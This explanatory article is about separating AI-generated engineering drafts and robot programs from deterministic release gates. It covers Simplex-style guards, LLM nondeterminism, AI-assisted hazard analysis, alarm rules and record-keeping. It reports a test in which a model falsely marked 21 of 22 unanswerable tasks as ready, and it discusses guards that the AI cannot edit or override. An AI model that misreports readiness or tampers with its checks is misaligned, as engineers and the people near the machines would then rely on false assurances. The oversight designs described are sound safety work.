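# Keeping Probabilistic AI Outputs out of Deterministic Safety Decisions in Engineering and Robot Programming

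## What is kept apart, and why

Engineers now use AI models to analyse designs, suggest options and write programs for machines. Most of these are large language models, which generate text, code or plans piece by piece. In safety-critical work, where a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, someone still has to make the release decision, which is whether a design, program or analysis may enter the next safety-relevant step or run on the machine.

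An AI system may propose an output, but only fixed checks and authorized people may release it. The AI system is the generator, and its output remains a candidate until it passes a gate, which is a rule that admits or rejects it. If a candidate is rejected, the work goes to a fallback that the engineers declared beforehand, such as a fresh attempt or a person doing the job by hand. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026). Tan points out that generating an artefact does not make it acceptable. Acceptance also needs a requirement, a checkable version of that requirement, a rule for admission and a course of action when the evidence falls short, and a more capable model supplies none of these.

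### The robot cell

Robot programming illustrates the separation well because a written instruction can lead quickly to physical movement. A robotic compilation pipeline is the series of steps that turns a task description into checked instructions a robot can execute. It is named after software compilers, which translate human-readable code into processor instructions. Typically, software first breaks the task into ordered actions (grasp, carry, place) and matches the words to actual objects and coordinates. A motion planner then computes a path that avoids collisions, and a further step assigns speeds and accelerations along it. The last step translates the result into the language of the robot's controller, which commands the joint motors. An AI model may perform one of the early steps or draft the whole program. Either way, a misreading at the start carries through to the final commands,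 which look precise even though they are wrong.

In an illustrative cell, a robot arm carries metal housings from a conveyor to an inspection table, where a technician often stands. An AI drafts a motion program from a written request to move the next twelve housings to the table and stack them in two rows. A site rule limits the tool speed to 250 millimetres per second inside a marked zone around the table. This figure is also illustrative; a real limit would come from the applicable standards and the risk assessment for that cell. A checking program computes the tool speed on every stretch of the path that enters the zone and rejects the draft if any speed exceeds the limit. If the draft passes, a named engineer signs the release; otherwise, a programmer writes the motion by hand.

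The AI's draft may be good or bad, and it may change from day to day, but neither affects the comparison with 250.

İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, built a system that works out from a written requirement which sensor coordinate a machine should use, and with which sign. A reversed sign can turn a stabilizing feedback loop into one that oscillates. Where a conventional parser could not handle the text, a small language model proposed an answer, and a deterministic gate released it only if both the coordinate and the sign followed from the text under a fixed grammar. İşcan gave the model 22 tasks that had no valid answer because the requirement omitted a fact or contradicted itself. The model still produced a plan marked ready for 21 of them, and the gate rejected all 21. The test used text alone, without hardware, so it is evidence about dividing the work between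 model and gate, but not about how a machine would have behaved.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart. From the text so far, the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

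p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator or the service provider chooses. Low values concentrate probability on the top-scoring token, and high values spread it more evenly. Hydari and Iqbal give four example tokens the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring token then has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2. Next, the decoder (the software that picks the token) draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token has a share of that interval equal to its probability, and the decoder picks the token whose share contains the number. If the four tokens were candidate speeds in the housing program, more than one draft in three at T = 1 would contain a speed other than the most probable one.

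The model adds each chosen token to the text and scores candidates for the next one from the longer text, so a single different draw can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects "active" records in one run and "active" or "pending" records in another. The two queries differ by a few characters but return different data. In a robot program, the equivalent might be a shifted waypoint or a missing slow-down command.

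A run that uses sampling can in principle be repeated exactly, because a pseudo-random generator is a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number, the seed. The same seed, model, input text, software and arithmetic produce the same output, token for token. The obvious way to make runs repeatable is therefore to fix the seed, or to set the temperature to zero, which in most implementations means always taking the top-scoring token.

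Neither is a guarantee on a shared commercial service. Computers round intermediate results, so the sum of three numbers can depend on the order of addition. In the fast routines that run language models, that order depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests processed together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different text alone than in a batch, even at temperature zero, because a difference in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The draft for the robot cell could therefore depend on what other customers sent to the same server at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where no token is overwhelmingly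 likely.

An operator who hosts the model can control some of this variation. Other variation comes from outside the arithmetic, such as when the provider updates the model or the AI reads a file that somebody edited overnight.

The case for separation should not rest on this variation, though. If the owner of the cell got an identical draft every time, a draft that moved the robot too fast would do so every time. Tan makes the general point that acceptance depends on the requirement and the evidence, whether or not the generator is stochastic.

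### Deterministic, reproducible, correct, safe

These four words describe different things, though people often use them as if each implied the next. If someone confuses them when making a release decision, the decision can go wrong without anyone noticing.

A process is deterministic if it gives the same result every time for the same inputs, versions and settings. A result is reproducible if someone can obtain it again later, which depends on record-keeping as much as on mathematics. A deterministic stress calculation is not reproducible in practice if nobody recorded the software version or the input file. An AI draft that the model might never write again can still serve as a fixed starting point for every later step if someone saves and identifies the file.

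A result is correct if it meets its specification. A correct speed checker passes only programs that obey the speed rule as the engineers wrote it. Determinism doesn't make a checker correct. Suppose the cell gets a new robot whose programs give speeds in metres per second, while the checker still reads every number as millimetres per second. The AI drafts a move through the zone at 1.5. The checker compares 1.5 with 250 and passes the program, but the true speed is 1,500 millimetres per second, six times the limit. Rerunning the check gives the same wrong result every time, so repetition adds no evidence that the result is correct.

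A carefully built deterministic gate can still make a false release, meaning that it releases something that does not meet the requirement. İşcan's gate, which was deterministic throughout, made no false releases among the 83 in the main experiment, but in later trials outside that benchmark, one release in 146 was false. Tan states the general lesson as "repeatability is not validation". This reflects an old engineering distinction between verification, which establishes that a product meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that the specified product is the right one for its purpose.

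Safety is broader still, because it belongs to a whole system in its surroundings. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates in the given context, and that level differs between commercial and military aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that hazards lie in the environment, and that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. In the robot cell, a program could obey the speed limit everywhere and still swing a sharp-edged housing past the technician's face at 200 millimetres per second. The checker would be correct to pass it, because the rule covers only speed.

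Experience in aviation suggests that this last gap is the dangerous one. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. They trace all modern aircraft failures to the requirements themselves or to the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose designers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. This record comes from an industry that reviews and tests its code slowly and at great expense. A speed checker written last month has no such record and could contain either kind of error.

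### Simplex and the guarded component

Control engineers faced a version of this problem well before language models existed. They wanted to use sophisticated controllers that performed well, but that nobody could fully verify, on plants that must not fail. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented a way to introduce new control software while the system keeps running, and demonstrated it on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, a co-author, generalized the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the approach as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

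*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have formally verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program works through a small verified layer that lets it rearrange the items in a list but never add, delete or alter one. When it finishes, the layer runs through the list once to check that the items are in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program does the sorting. The output is correct whatever the fast component is, and Sha notes that it could even be a human.

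A controller is harder to check, because often nobody can determine whether a given steering command is correct. Simplex therefore predicts only whether the command would leave the plant within the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the complex controller's command without proof that it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747 with more than 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

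One of Sha's conditions is that faults in the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software that guards it. This applies directly to AI-drafted programs. In the robot cell, the AI must have no way to edit the checker, the boundary of the zone or the number 250, although its output may change which program arrives at the gate.

The analogy has limits. Simplex acts while the machine runs and always has a working controller in reserve, but a release decision comes before the machine moves, and its fallback may deliver nothing until a person has time to do the work. The sorting example also makes checking look easier than it is for a robot cell. Sorting's entire requirement is "the same items, in order", so any output that passes the check is correct. The speed limit in the cell is one requirement among many, and most of the others are harder to write down.

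Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to AI. They argue that where engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the architecture has to compensate, for example with a guard, which is a simpler, strongly assured component that checks the weak one's behaviour at runtime. A guard suits tasks where a result is easier to check than to construct. Learned components are an obvious case for one. The National Academies observe that these components have significant error rates and are specified by a set of training examples, which is always incomplete, instead of the written functional specification of a traditional component. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the alternative of adjusting the model until it seems trustworthy, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They also discuss adding a second, independently developed component that does the same job. This probably makes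 the system safer, but engineers struggle to show by how much because they cannot assume that the two components fail independently. Tan names this paper as the closest prior work and applies its concern to the individual steps of an engineering workflow instead of the running machine.

In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call for "safe use of AI" in place of "safe AI", treating AI components as untrusted black boxes checked from outside. They concede that some guards need AI themselves, because perception is hard to provide without it. The illustrative cell avoids this because its zone is marked on the floor, so arithmetic is enough. If the rule were to slow down whenever a person approaches, and a camera with learned recognition detected the person, the comparison with 250 would still be deterministic, but whether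 it applied at any given moment would depend on a probabilistic output.

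## What AI may do before a release decision

Separating the generator from the gate leaves open which jobs the AI should have. In the robot cell, drafting the motion program, computing the tool speeds and listing the hazards are different kinds of work. In October 2026, Tan proposed deciding unit by unit what the AI should do. A common cautious policy is instead to have a person review everything the AI produces. Tan objects that this policy leaves no record of what the reviewer checked or against which specification, and that a fixed check, or no AI at all, suits some work better.

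### Five regimes

A workflow unit is a piece of work uniform enough for a single rule to govern it. One activity often contains several units. A test report, for instance, has numbers that a program can compare with the source data and an explanation that only an engineer can judge. Each unit falls under one of five regimes, A to E, which determine how its deliverable (the result that later steps use) is produced. In the table, a formalization is the checkable version of a requirement originally stated in words, and a checker is sound if it accepts only what satisfies the formalization.

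| Regime | What the AI does | What releases the result | What the regime guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterministic gate | Produces a candidate | A checker accepts it against an approved formalization | Every admitted candidate satisfies the formalization, if the checker is sound |
| B: statistical gate | Produces a candidate | A score passes a threshold calibrated on labelled examples | A bounded error rate among admitted candidates, over a stated population |
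| C (assist) | Gives advice | An authorized person produces the deliverable | A named person made it, and the AI advice carries a label |
| C (adjudicate) | Produces a draft | An authorized person accepts the draft | No draft goes out without recorded acceptance |
| D: retained tool | Nothing | An established deterministic tool produces the deliverable | No AI artefact replaces the tool's output |
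| E: no AI | Nothing | Usually, people do the work | No AI artefact contributes |

Tan does not rank the regimes, because their guarantees are of different kinds. Regime A provides a logical guarantee about each admitted candidate, B provides a statistical guarantee about a population, and C records who decided. A sound checker for a narrow formalization may leave more of the requirement untested than a statistical gate for a broad one. C provides the weakest guarantee about the result itself, because an engineer with the authority to accept a draft can still be wrong about it.

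Before classifying anything, engineers split the work into units and write down each unit's requirement and the conditions its inputs must meet. If a unit needs a formalization, writing that formalization is a unit of its own and goes through the same procedure, so an AI-drafted rule cannot slip into a gate without review. The classification then runs through these questions in order:

1. Does an established deterministic tool, with validation evidence, already produce the result, and would AI add nothing that justifies its use? If so, the unit is D.
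2. Otherwise, can AI contribute, and do the rules permit it? If not, the unit is E.
3. May something the AI produces become the deliverable? If not, the unit is C (assist).
4. Is there an approved formalization, and a checker with evidence of its soundness? If so, the unit is A.
5. Failing that, is there an approved formalization and a calibrated statistical gate? If so, the unit is B.
6. Any unit that remains is C (adjudicate).

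The fourth and fifth questions cover only mechanisms that already exist. If somebody could write a checker next month, engineers may record A as the target, but the unit does not count as A until the checker exists. The last step is to check whether every condition behind the assigned regime currently has adequate evidence. If any condition lacks it, for example because nobody has the authority to accept drafts, the unit proceeds without AI.

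In the robot cell, the procedure classifies four units in four ways. Computing the tool speed along a path is D because a tested program already does it and AI would add nothing. Drafting the motion program is A for speed because no established tool does the job, the owner allows an AI draft to become the program, and the speed rule has both a formalization and a checker. Other aspects of the program, such as whether it makes the robot swing a sharp-edged housing past the technician's face, have no formalization yet. A named engineer must accept or reject the draft on those points, so that unit is C (adjudicate). Writing the hazard list is C (assist) because the owner welcomes AI suggestions but requires the safety engineer to write the list.

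None of the four is B, which requires similar jobs that recur, a fixed model version and trusted labels for a sample of the jobs. E would cover a technician measuring the marked zone with a tape measure, because the AI can't help with that.

Splitting a requirement can leave part of it unchecked. Suppose the owner tells the engineer to review everything except speed, because the checker handles speed. But the checker covers only the marked zone, so nobody checks speed outside it. Tan therefore asks for evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, but concedes that this evidence rests on judgement. Several of the procedure's questions also rest on judgement, including whether AI adds enough value to justify its use, so two competent teams could classify the same work differently. Tan tried the framework on one author-led wing-spar analysis, in which one of 17 units was classified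 as A, six as D and ten as one of the two forms of C.

### Hazard analysis

An AI that only advises can still affect what gets released, because engineers write checks for the hazards they have listed. An AI-assisted hazard analysis uses a description of the machine, its surroundings and its tasks to list ways the machine could cause harm. The safety engineer turns these into constraints and then into checks. If the list for the robot cell omits the housing at face height, no constraint or check will cover it, and the program can pass every check with that hazard still present.

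Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tackle part of this problem with a fixed grid. Their tool follows Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats a system as a set of controllers issuing control actions and looks for actions that are unsafe in context, even if no part has broken. For every action, STPA considers four types of error:

- the controller does not give the action;
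- it gives the action when doing so is unsafe;
- it gives the action at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it stops the action too soon or continues it too long.

The work is tedious, and a model that writes a free-form list can miss combinations. In this tool, the model first proposes the losses to avoid, the hazards and the control structure. A deterministic engine then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and error type. The model can only fill these slots, each with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. For each unsafe action, the engine adds a slot for the constraint that would prevent it. In the robot cell, "reduce speed on entering the zone" would get four slots, one for each error type, such as slowing down too late. With three controllers and five actions each, the engine would create 60 slots (3 × 5 × 4).

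Eight fixed checks then run on the finished analysis. For example, they look for vague wording such as "adequate" and for cited standards missing from a reference list. The tool withholds the PDF meant for distribution until the errors are corrected or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

The grid is complete only for the controllers and actions in it. The engineer can supply candidate actions, but the engine builds the grid from a control structure that the model generates. If the model leaves out a controller, the grid has no slots for it and still looks full.

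Tetteh and colleagues ran models from five vendors on three systems: an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing controller for a drone. With identical settings, the average number of unsafe control actions the models listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the team reran four of the models with different random seeds, each model's count mostly stayed close to its earlier value, so the gap reflects the choice of model more than chance. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a fourfold spread makes a full grid weak evidence of a thorough analysis. Eight of DeepSeek V3's answers also broke off partway. The tool logged them as "not applicable" and kept an audit trail, but an engineer could mistake those entries for reasoned dismissals. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

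A second experiment tested whether written rules improve the model's behavior. The team wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a standard or dropping an error type, and graded 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 2. Without rules, the mean score was 1.03. Adding 21 rules specific to hazard analysis raised the mean to 1.85 and the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest raised the mean only to 1.05.

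These scores measure how responsibly the model writes, not whether it finds the hazards. The team used its own rubric, and no practising safety engineers have independently scored the same analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which about half of the unsafe control actions listed by ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction.

A fixed list of actions also suits a cell that stacks housings all day much better than it suits a household robot. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that listing functions in advance fails for robots that take open-ended instructions, because each instruction can create behaviour that is not on the list.

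### Option generation

An AI that generates options takes a goal and some constraints and returns alternatives, often with a ranking and reasons. A planner or programmer then picks one to develop. The gate later tests that option against its rules but does not compare it with others, so the gate cannot detect that a safer option was missing.

Suppose the cell's owner asks for ways to bring the housings to the table. The AI offers three routes that all cross the marked zone, at 150, 200 and 240 millimetres per second, and all three would pass the speed check. If the table were turned around, the robot could unload from the far side without entering the zone. If the AI does not offer this layout and nobody else thinks of it, the cell runs with an avoidable hazard, and the records show only that the check was passed.

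The reasons given with an option can make the problem worse. Tan cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Under C (assist), the person who decides must record which AI material contributed and why they made their choice. The record helps a later reviewer trace where the options came from, but it does not supply the missing option. Before asking the AI, the planner can address that gap more directly by sketching at least one layout that eliminates the hazard.

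### Anomaly detection and the one-way rule

An anomaly detector takes sensor readings or, in the robot cell, the motion program itself, and returns a score or an alarm. Operators and maintenance engineers use it to decide what to inspect. It can influence a release decision most easily when it raises no alarms, because after months without one, people start to see this as proof that the machine is healthy and propose skipping an inspection.

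The safeguard is a one-way rule: an alarm may add a hold, but the absence of an alarm may not waive a check. A program is then eligible for release only if

all required checks pass AND no alarm is unresolved.

Removing the second condition gives the rule that applied before anyone installed the detector, so every program released with the detector would also have been released without it. A poor detector can delay good work, but it cannot add false releases as long as nobody relaxes the checks because of it.

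In an illustrative case, 20 of 10,000 motion programs are faulty. The detector catches 90% of the faulty programs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. It catches 18 faulty programs, misses 2 and wrongly holds 499 of the 9,980 sound ones. Engineers have 517 holds to review, and only about one in 29 is genuine. At 15 minutes each, the false holds take about 125 hours.

A program that raises no alarm is less likely to be faulty. One program in 500 was faulty at the start, compared with about one in 4,700 among the 9,483 that raised no alarm. But if the owner waives the speed check for those programs, the two faulty ones that the detector missed will run on the robot unchecked, and nobody will know which two they are. The 90% detection rate was also measured on past faults. If the detector catches only half of next year's faults, 10 out of 20 will go undetected.

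*Assured autonomy* (2025) treats the alarm threshold as a trade-off among missed detections, false alarms, delays and the workload of human reviewers. The one-way rule makes this trade-off less dangerous, because a missed fault still has to pass the ordinary checks. False alarms still matter for safety, because overloaded reviewers stop looking closely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload, stale data and wrong thresholds among the ways monitors fail. It recommends keeping local protection in place for when central monitoring is unavailable.

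Helicopter maintenance provides a documented case of misplaced trust in the absence of an alert, though the monitoring system was conventional, not AI. On 1 April 2009, the main rotor gearbox of a Super Puma failed over the North Sea, and both pilots and all 14 passengers died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The helicopter had a magnetic detector that picks up metal chips from worn gears. The UK AAIB's *Report on the Accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) found that the monitoring system had recorded 667 chip warnings on 24 March. Nobody investigated them because the ground station, which processes the recorded data, had generated no alert. The report also found that the station's summary screens show no alerts if the data card has not been closed down correctly.

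No one investigated the warnings. On 25 March, maintenance staff also found a metal particle on the detector and misidentified its material. The AAIB lists the response to that particle as a contributory factor in the crash, but does not list the missing alert as one.

A later assessment suggests that the lack of a detector warning was weak evidence that that gearbox was sound. According to *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of a related accident, the chip detectors in the part that failed picked up only about 12% of the metallic debris. In that accident, in Norway in 2016, a gearbox of similar design failed without warning and 13 people died.

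People can also notice an alarm and respond too weakly. The AAIB's *Eurocopter AS332-L2, Super Puma, G-JSAR* describes another helicopter whose monitoring system had detected a potential gearbox problem. Those responsible decided to keep it flying while they watched the readings closely, and a drive shaft fractured during that period. The crew landed on a nearby platform as soon as a warning light came on. If the first alarm had triggered a hold, the helicopter would have stayed on the ground until someone resolved the alarm.

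A recent factory trial both followed and broke the one-way rule. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) of the robot company Neuromeka describe a robot that inserted and soldered 324 cables on a live motor production line. Twice, the software that detects a successful insertion triggered too early, and the cable later came loose. The factory kept its routine pull and electrical tests for finished motors, so the robot's own success signal did not replace them. However, the cell had no fence. A neural network monitored the area, and the robot slowed or stopped when the network detected someone nearby. When it detected nobody, the robot worked at normal speed, so the cell relied on that result instead of a physical barrier.

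If a machine is already moving, holding it means stopping it. In the system described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the monitor rejects every further action once it has halted the robot, so the AI planner cannot override it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested an automatic stop on a robot arm. The arm left its safe region in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. That is a large improvement, but the arm still left the safe region in about one faulty run in ten. The response must also come in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) counts detection without a timely and available response as evidence of diagnosis, not protection.

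### The competence shadow

Skipping an inspection because no alarm sounded is an example of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. It causes errors of omission, like this one, and errors of commission, in which someone follows the system's wrong advice. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it.

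Siddique argues that AI-assisted hazard analysis has a related problem, the "competence shadow", in which gaps in the AI's competence narrow what the engineer considers. An engineer might correct every error on the AI's list and still miss hazards the list leaves out. Siddique describes four mechanisms. The AI's categories frame the problem, so hazards outside them are harder to think of. Engineers spend most of their time verifying the AI's entries, because that task has a clear end, and less searching for new hazards. When they do find a hazard the AI missed, they tend to doubt themselves. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis.

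Siddique turns this into a formula. Let q_h be the share of hazards that an engineer finds alone and q_AI the share that the AI finds. If the AI goes first and one engineer reviews its list, the expected share found is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × t × q_h

Here t is the fraction of the usual analysis time that remains, and a is the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives the first three mechanisms. Siddique sets a at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, t at 0.6, q_h at 0.85 and q_AI at 0.65. Q is then 0.68, so the engineer does worse with the AI than alone. Similar formulas cover three other ways of working:

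| Way of working | Computed share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone (baseline) | 85% |
| AI first, then an engineer reviews its list | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| Engineer first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These figures come from a model, and Siddique says its parameter values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Some of the arithmetic is also doubtful. Siddique states that the AI-first approach stops doing harm once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives about 84%. The 88% for separate work is for three engineers, while the baseline has one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%, which is less than that engineer finds alone, even though adding a second list cannot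 remove hazards from the first.

The case against going AI-first also depends on the AI being weaker than the engineer. If the AI found 90% of hazards, the formula would put the AI-first result at 91%, above the baseline. Showing that an AI had reached that level on a real project would be hard because, as Siddique points out, nobody can know every hazard before a machine goes into service. Researchers could plant known hazards in test cases, but that would test the AI only on the kinds of hazard they thought to plant.

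Most evidence for the direction of the effect comes from other fields. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This makes the effect plausible in safety engineering but does not show how large it is there.

The main mitigation is for engineers to write their own hazard list before they see the AI's, and only then use the AI to look for gaps. Tan lets a team record this as an obligation but does not make the guarantee of regime C depend on it. Tan also leaves open whether AI advice improves or degrades decisions in a given case. Siddique also wants managers to protect the time for analysis, and assessors to ask how each hazard table was produced, because a carefully reasoned table can look identical to a lightly edited AI draft. The owner of the robot cell could extend the one-way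 rule to hazard lists, so that the AI may add a hazard to the engineer's list but its failure to mention one is no reason to remove it.

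## Turning an AI output into a controlled input

When a language model returns a motion program, the program is just text in a browser window or a temporary file. It can change, disappear or get mixed up with another draft, so nobody can safely release it yet. Engineers first have to turn it into a controlled input, which is an artefact that is fixed, identified, reviewed and approved, so that they can rerun later stages from it without calling the AI again. This takes eight steps, most of which are the kind of record-keeping that engineering offices already do for drawings and code.

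### From draft to approved copy

The first step is to save the output exactly as the model returned it. In the robot cell, if a programmer pastes the draft into the robot's editor, corrects a coordinate along the way and closes the window, nobody can tell afterwards which numbers came from the model. Failed attempts belong in the archive too, because a team that saves only the drafts that pass can't tell later how many attempts the model needed. In the wing-spar study, an early run of the gate failed because of an operator's path error, and Tan kept it on file as an invalid run.

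The saved file then needs an identifier that depends on its content. A content hash is a short string that a standard algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from every byte of a file. Changing one digit of one speed gives a completely different string. Without a hash, the approval refers only to a file name such as "stack_final", so someone could replace a slow program with a fast one and the new program would still count as approved. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed, not that the program is safe.

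Next, someone records where the file came from: the model and its version, the prompt, the settings and any documents the model could read. Tan's record for an AI-written CAD program lists the model (Claude Opus 5.5), hashes of the prompt and the output, and the fact that the model started with no conversation history and no access to the checker. It also lists two things Tan could not establish, because the provider's interface did not report which model had run and offered no way to enforce the reasoning setting in the plan. A cell owner who skips this step can still run the frozen program. But if the provider announces months later that one model version confuses units, the owner cannot tell which of 300 programs came from it.

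The next step is a structure check, in which software confirms that the file is complete, contains every required section, uses only commands the controller knows and states its units. This takes little effort, so it should happen before anyone reads the draft. Without it, a reader may mistake a draft that breaks off before the slow-down command for a short but complete program. Tan's gate required a single output file that declared metres as its unit. A similar rule in the robot cell would have stopped the program that gave its speed as 1.5 without a unit.

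The fifth step is to review the content against the requirement rather than the prompt. If the programmer forgot to mention the technician in the prompt, a program that follows it faithfully may still be unsafe. Reviewers can easily end up checking the draft against the prompt because it is shorter and right in front of them. The gate checks speed against the requirement, and an engineer checks the rest.

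An authorized person then accepts or rejects the exact file that the hash identifies. If a team skips this step, people tend to start using the program without approval, because it is on the server, it has passed some checks, and each person assumes that somebody else released it.

After approval, the file goes under change control. Any edit, even moving a waypoint by 40 millimetres, creates a new candidate with a new hash, and that candidate goes through the steps again. Changes outside the file, such as a new gripper or a moved table, can also undermine an approval, so the owner should list them in advance. Tan similarly treats a changed checkable rule as a new version and requires engineers to re-evaluate every gate that depends on it.

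Finally, later steps may read only the approved copy, and they compare its hash before using it. If the controller can load a program from the programmer's laptop, it can run one that hasn't gone through the other seven steps. Tan's workflow enforced this rule in software. The meshing program, which divides the geometry into small elements for the stress calculation, accepted only geometry that the gate had admitted. The solver started only after a separate checker had passed all 21 of its input files.

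Record-keeping can also fail. Before the AI generated anything, Tan froze a list of 61 hashes covering the specifications, criteria and tools. According to the final report, all 61 still matched after the run, but nobody preserved the output of that comparison. Tan repeated the comparison on 2 October 2026 and got the same result, but reported the two results separately because a later match cannot replace evidence from the time of the run.

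### Why rerunning the model is no substitute

A team that keeps only the prompt instead of archiving the program may be unable to reproduce it, because a model can generate a different program from the same prompt even at temperature zero. Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how often this happens.

*GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which only the load on a server changed, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed with it. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 188 requests that each required a function call, a structured command that other software executes. When the shape of the batch changed, 2 of the commands changed.

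These rates look low because they count final answers or commands. Qi and colleagues also compared whole texts, and under ordinary batching, two runs of the same request processed alongside different requests matched only 52.59% of the time. Many of those differences may be harmless rewording. But most of the text in a motion program is coordinates and speeds, so the cell owner should expect a disagreement rate somewhere between those for final answers and whole texts, and cannot know in advance where it will fall.

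The same prompt can produce different text even when it is the only request in the batch. Qi and colleagues observed this when they sent one prompt repeatedly to a single processor. At the 280th position, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token first. The cause was a default attention routine, and the variation stopped when the team turned it off.

Some models do not accept a temperature of zero. *M-GATE* (2026) notes this for several reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports the same of GPT-5 and measured how much its results varied by running it three times on 43 requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. A stable average can therefore hide changes in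 the individual results on which release decisions depend.

Batch-invariant inference removes one cause of the variation by replacing the routines for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). With such routines, the 1,000 runs at Thinking Machines Lab all produced the same text. The lab attributes the variation to changes in server load, which occur on every kind of hardware (quoted in Willison, 2025), so switching to another type of processor would not remove it.

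Making inference repeatable has slowed it down. *GYROval* reports a throughput loss of roughly 33%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch of 11 by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own method, which fixes only the few settings that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. If that result holds up elsewhere, lost speed will soon stop being a good argument against repeatable inference.

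The better argument is how much has to stay the same. Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment (the serving software and its build, the type of processor, the number of processors sharing the work), T the settings fixed before serving, and B the state of the batch. Batch invariance means that y stays the same when only B changes. The other five must still match. The guarantee that Qi and colleagues give is narrower in one respect, because it also fixes the batch size.

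Suppose an accident investigator wants the housing program five years after its release. The investigator could retrieve the frozen file with a disk and a hash. Regenerating the program would require the old weights, the old software build and the same type of processor, but the cell's owner used a commercial service and controls only the prompt and perhaps the seed. Repeatable inference is still useful because a third party could rerun a model to confirm that it wrote the recorded draft. That would support the record of origin, but it would not make the program any more fit for release.

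### Writing the code once

The compile-once pattern applies the same idea to software that runs many times. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, have a model write a short function, usually 20 to 50 lines, inside a tested template. The code then goes through four automatic stages:

1. a security scan for known weaknesses;
2. a syntax and type check;
3. a trial run in an isolated environment;
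4. a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers.

If the code fails a stage, the model generates it again using the error messages. Code that passes all four stages runs as ordinary software, and the model no longer determines what happens next.

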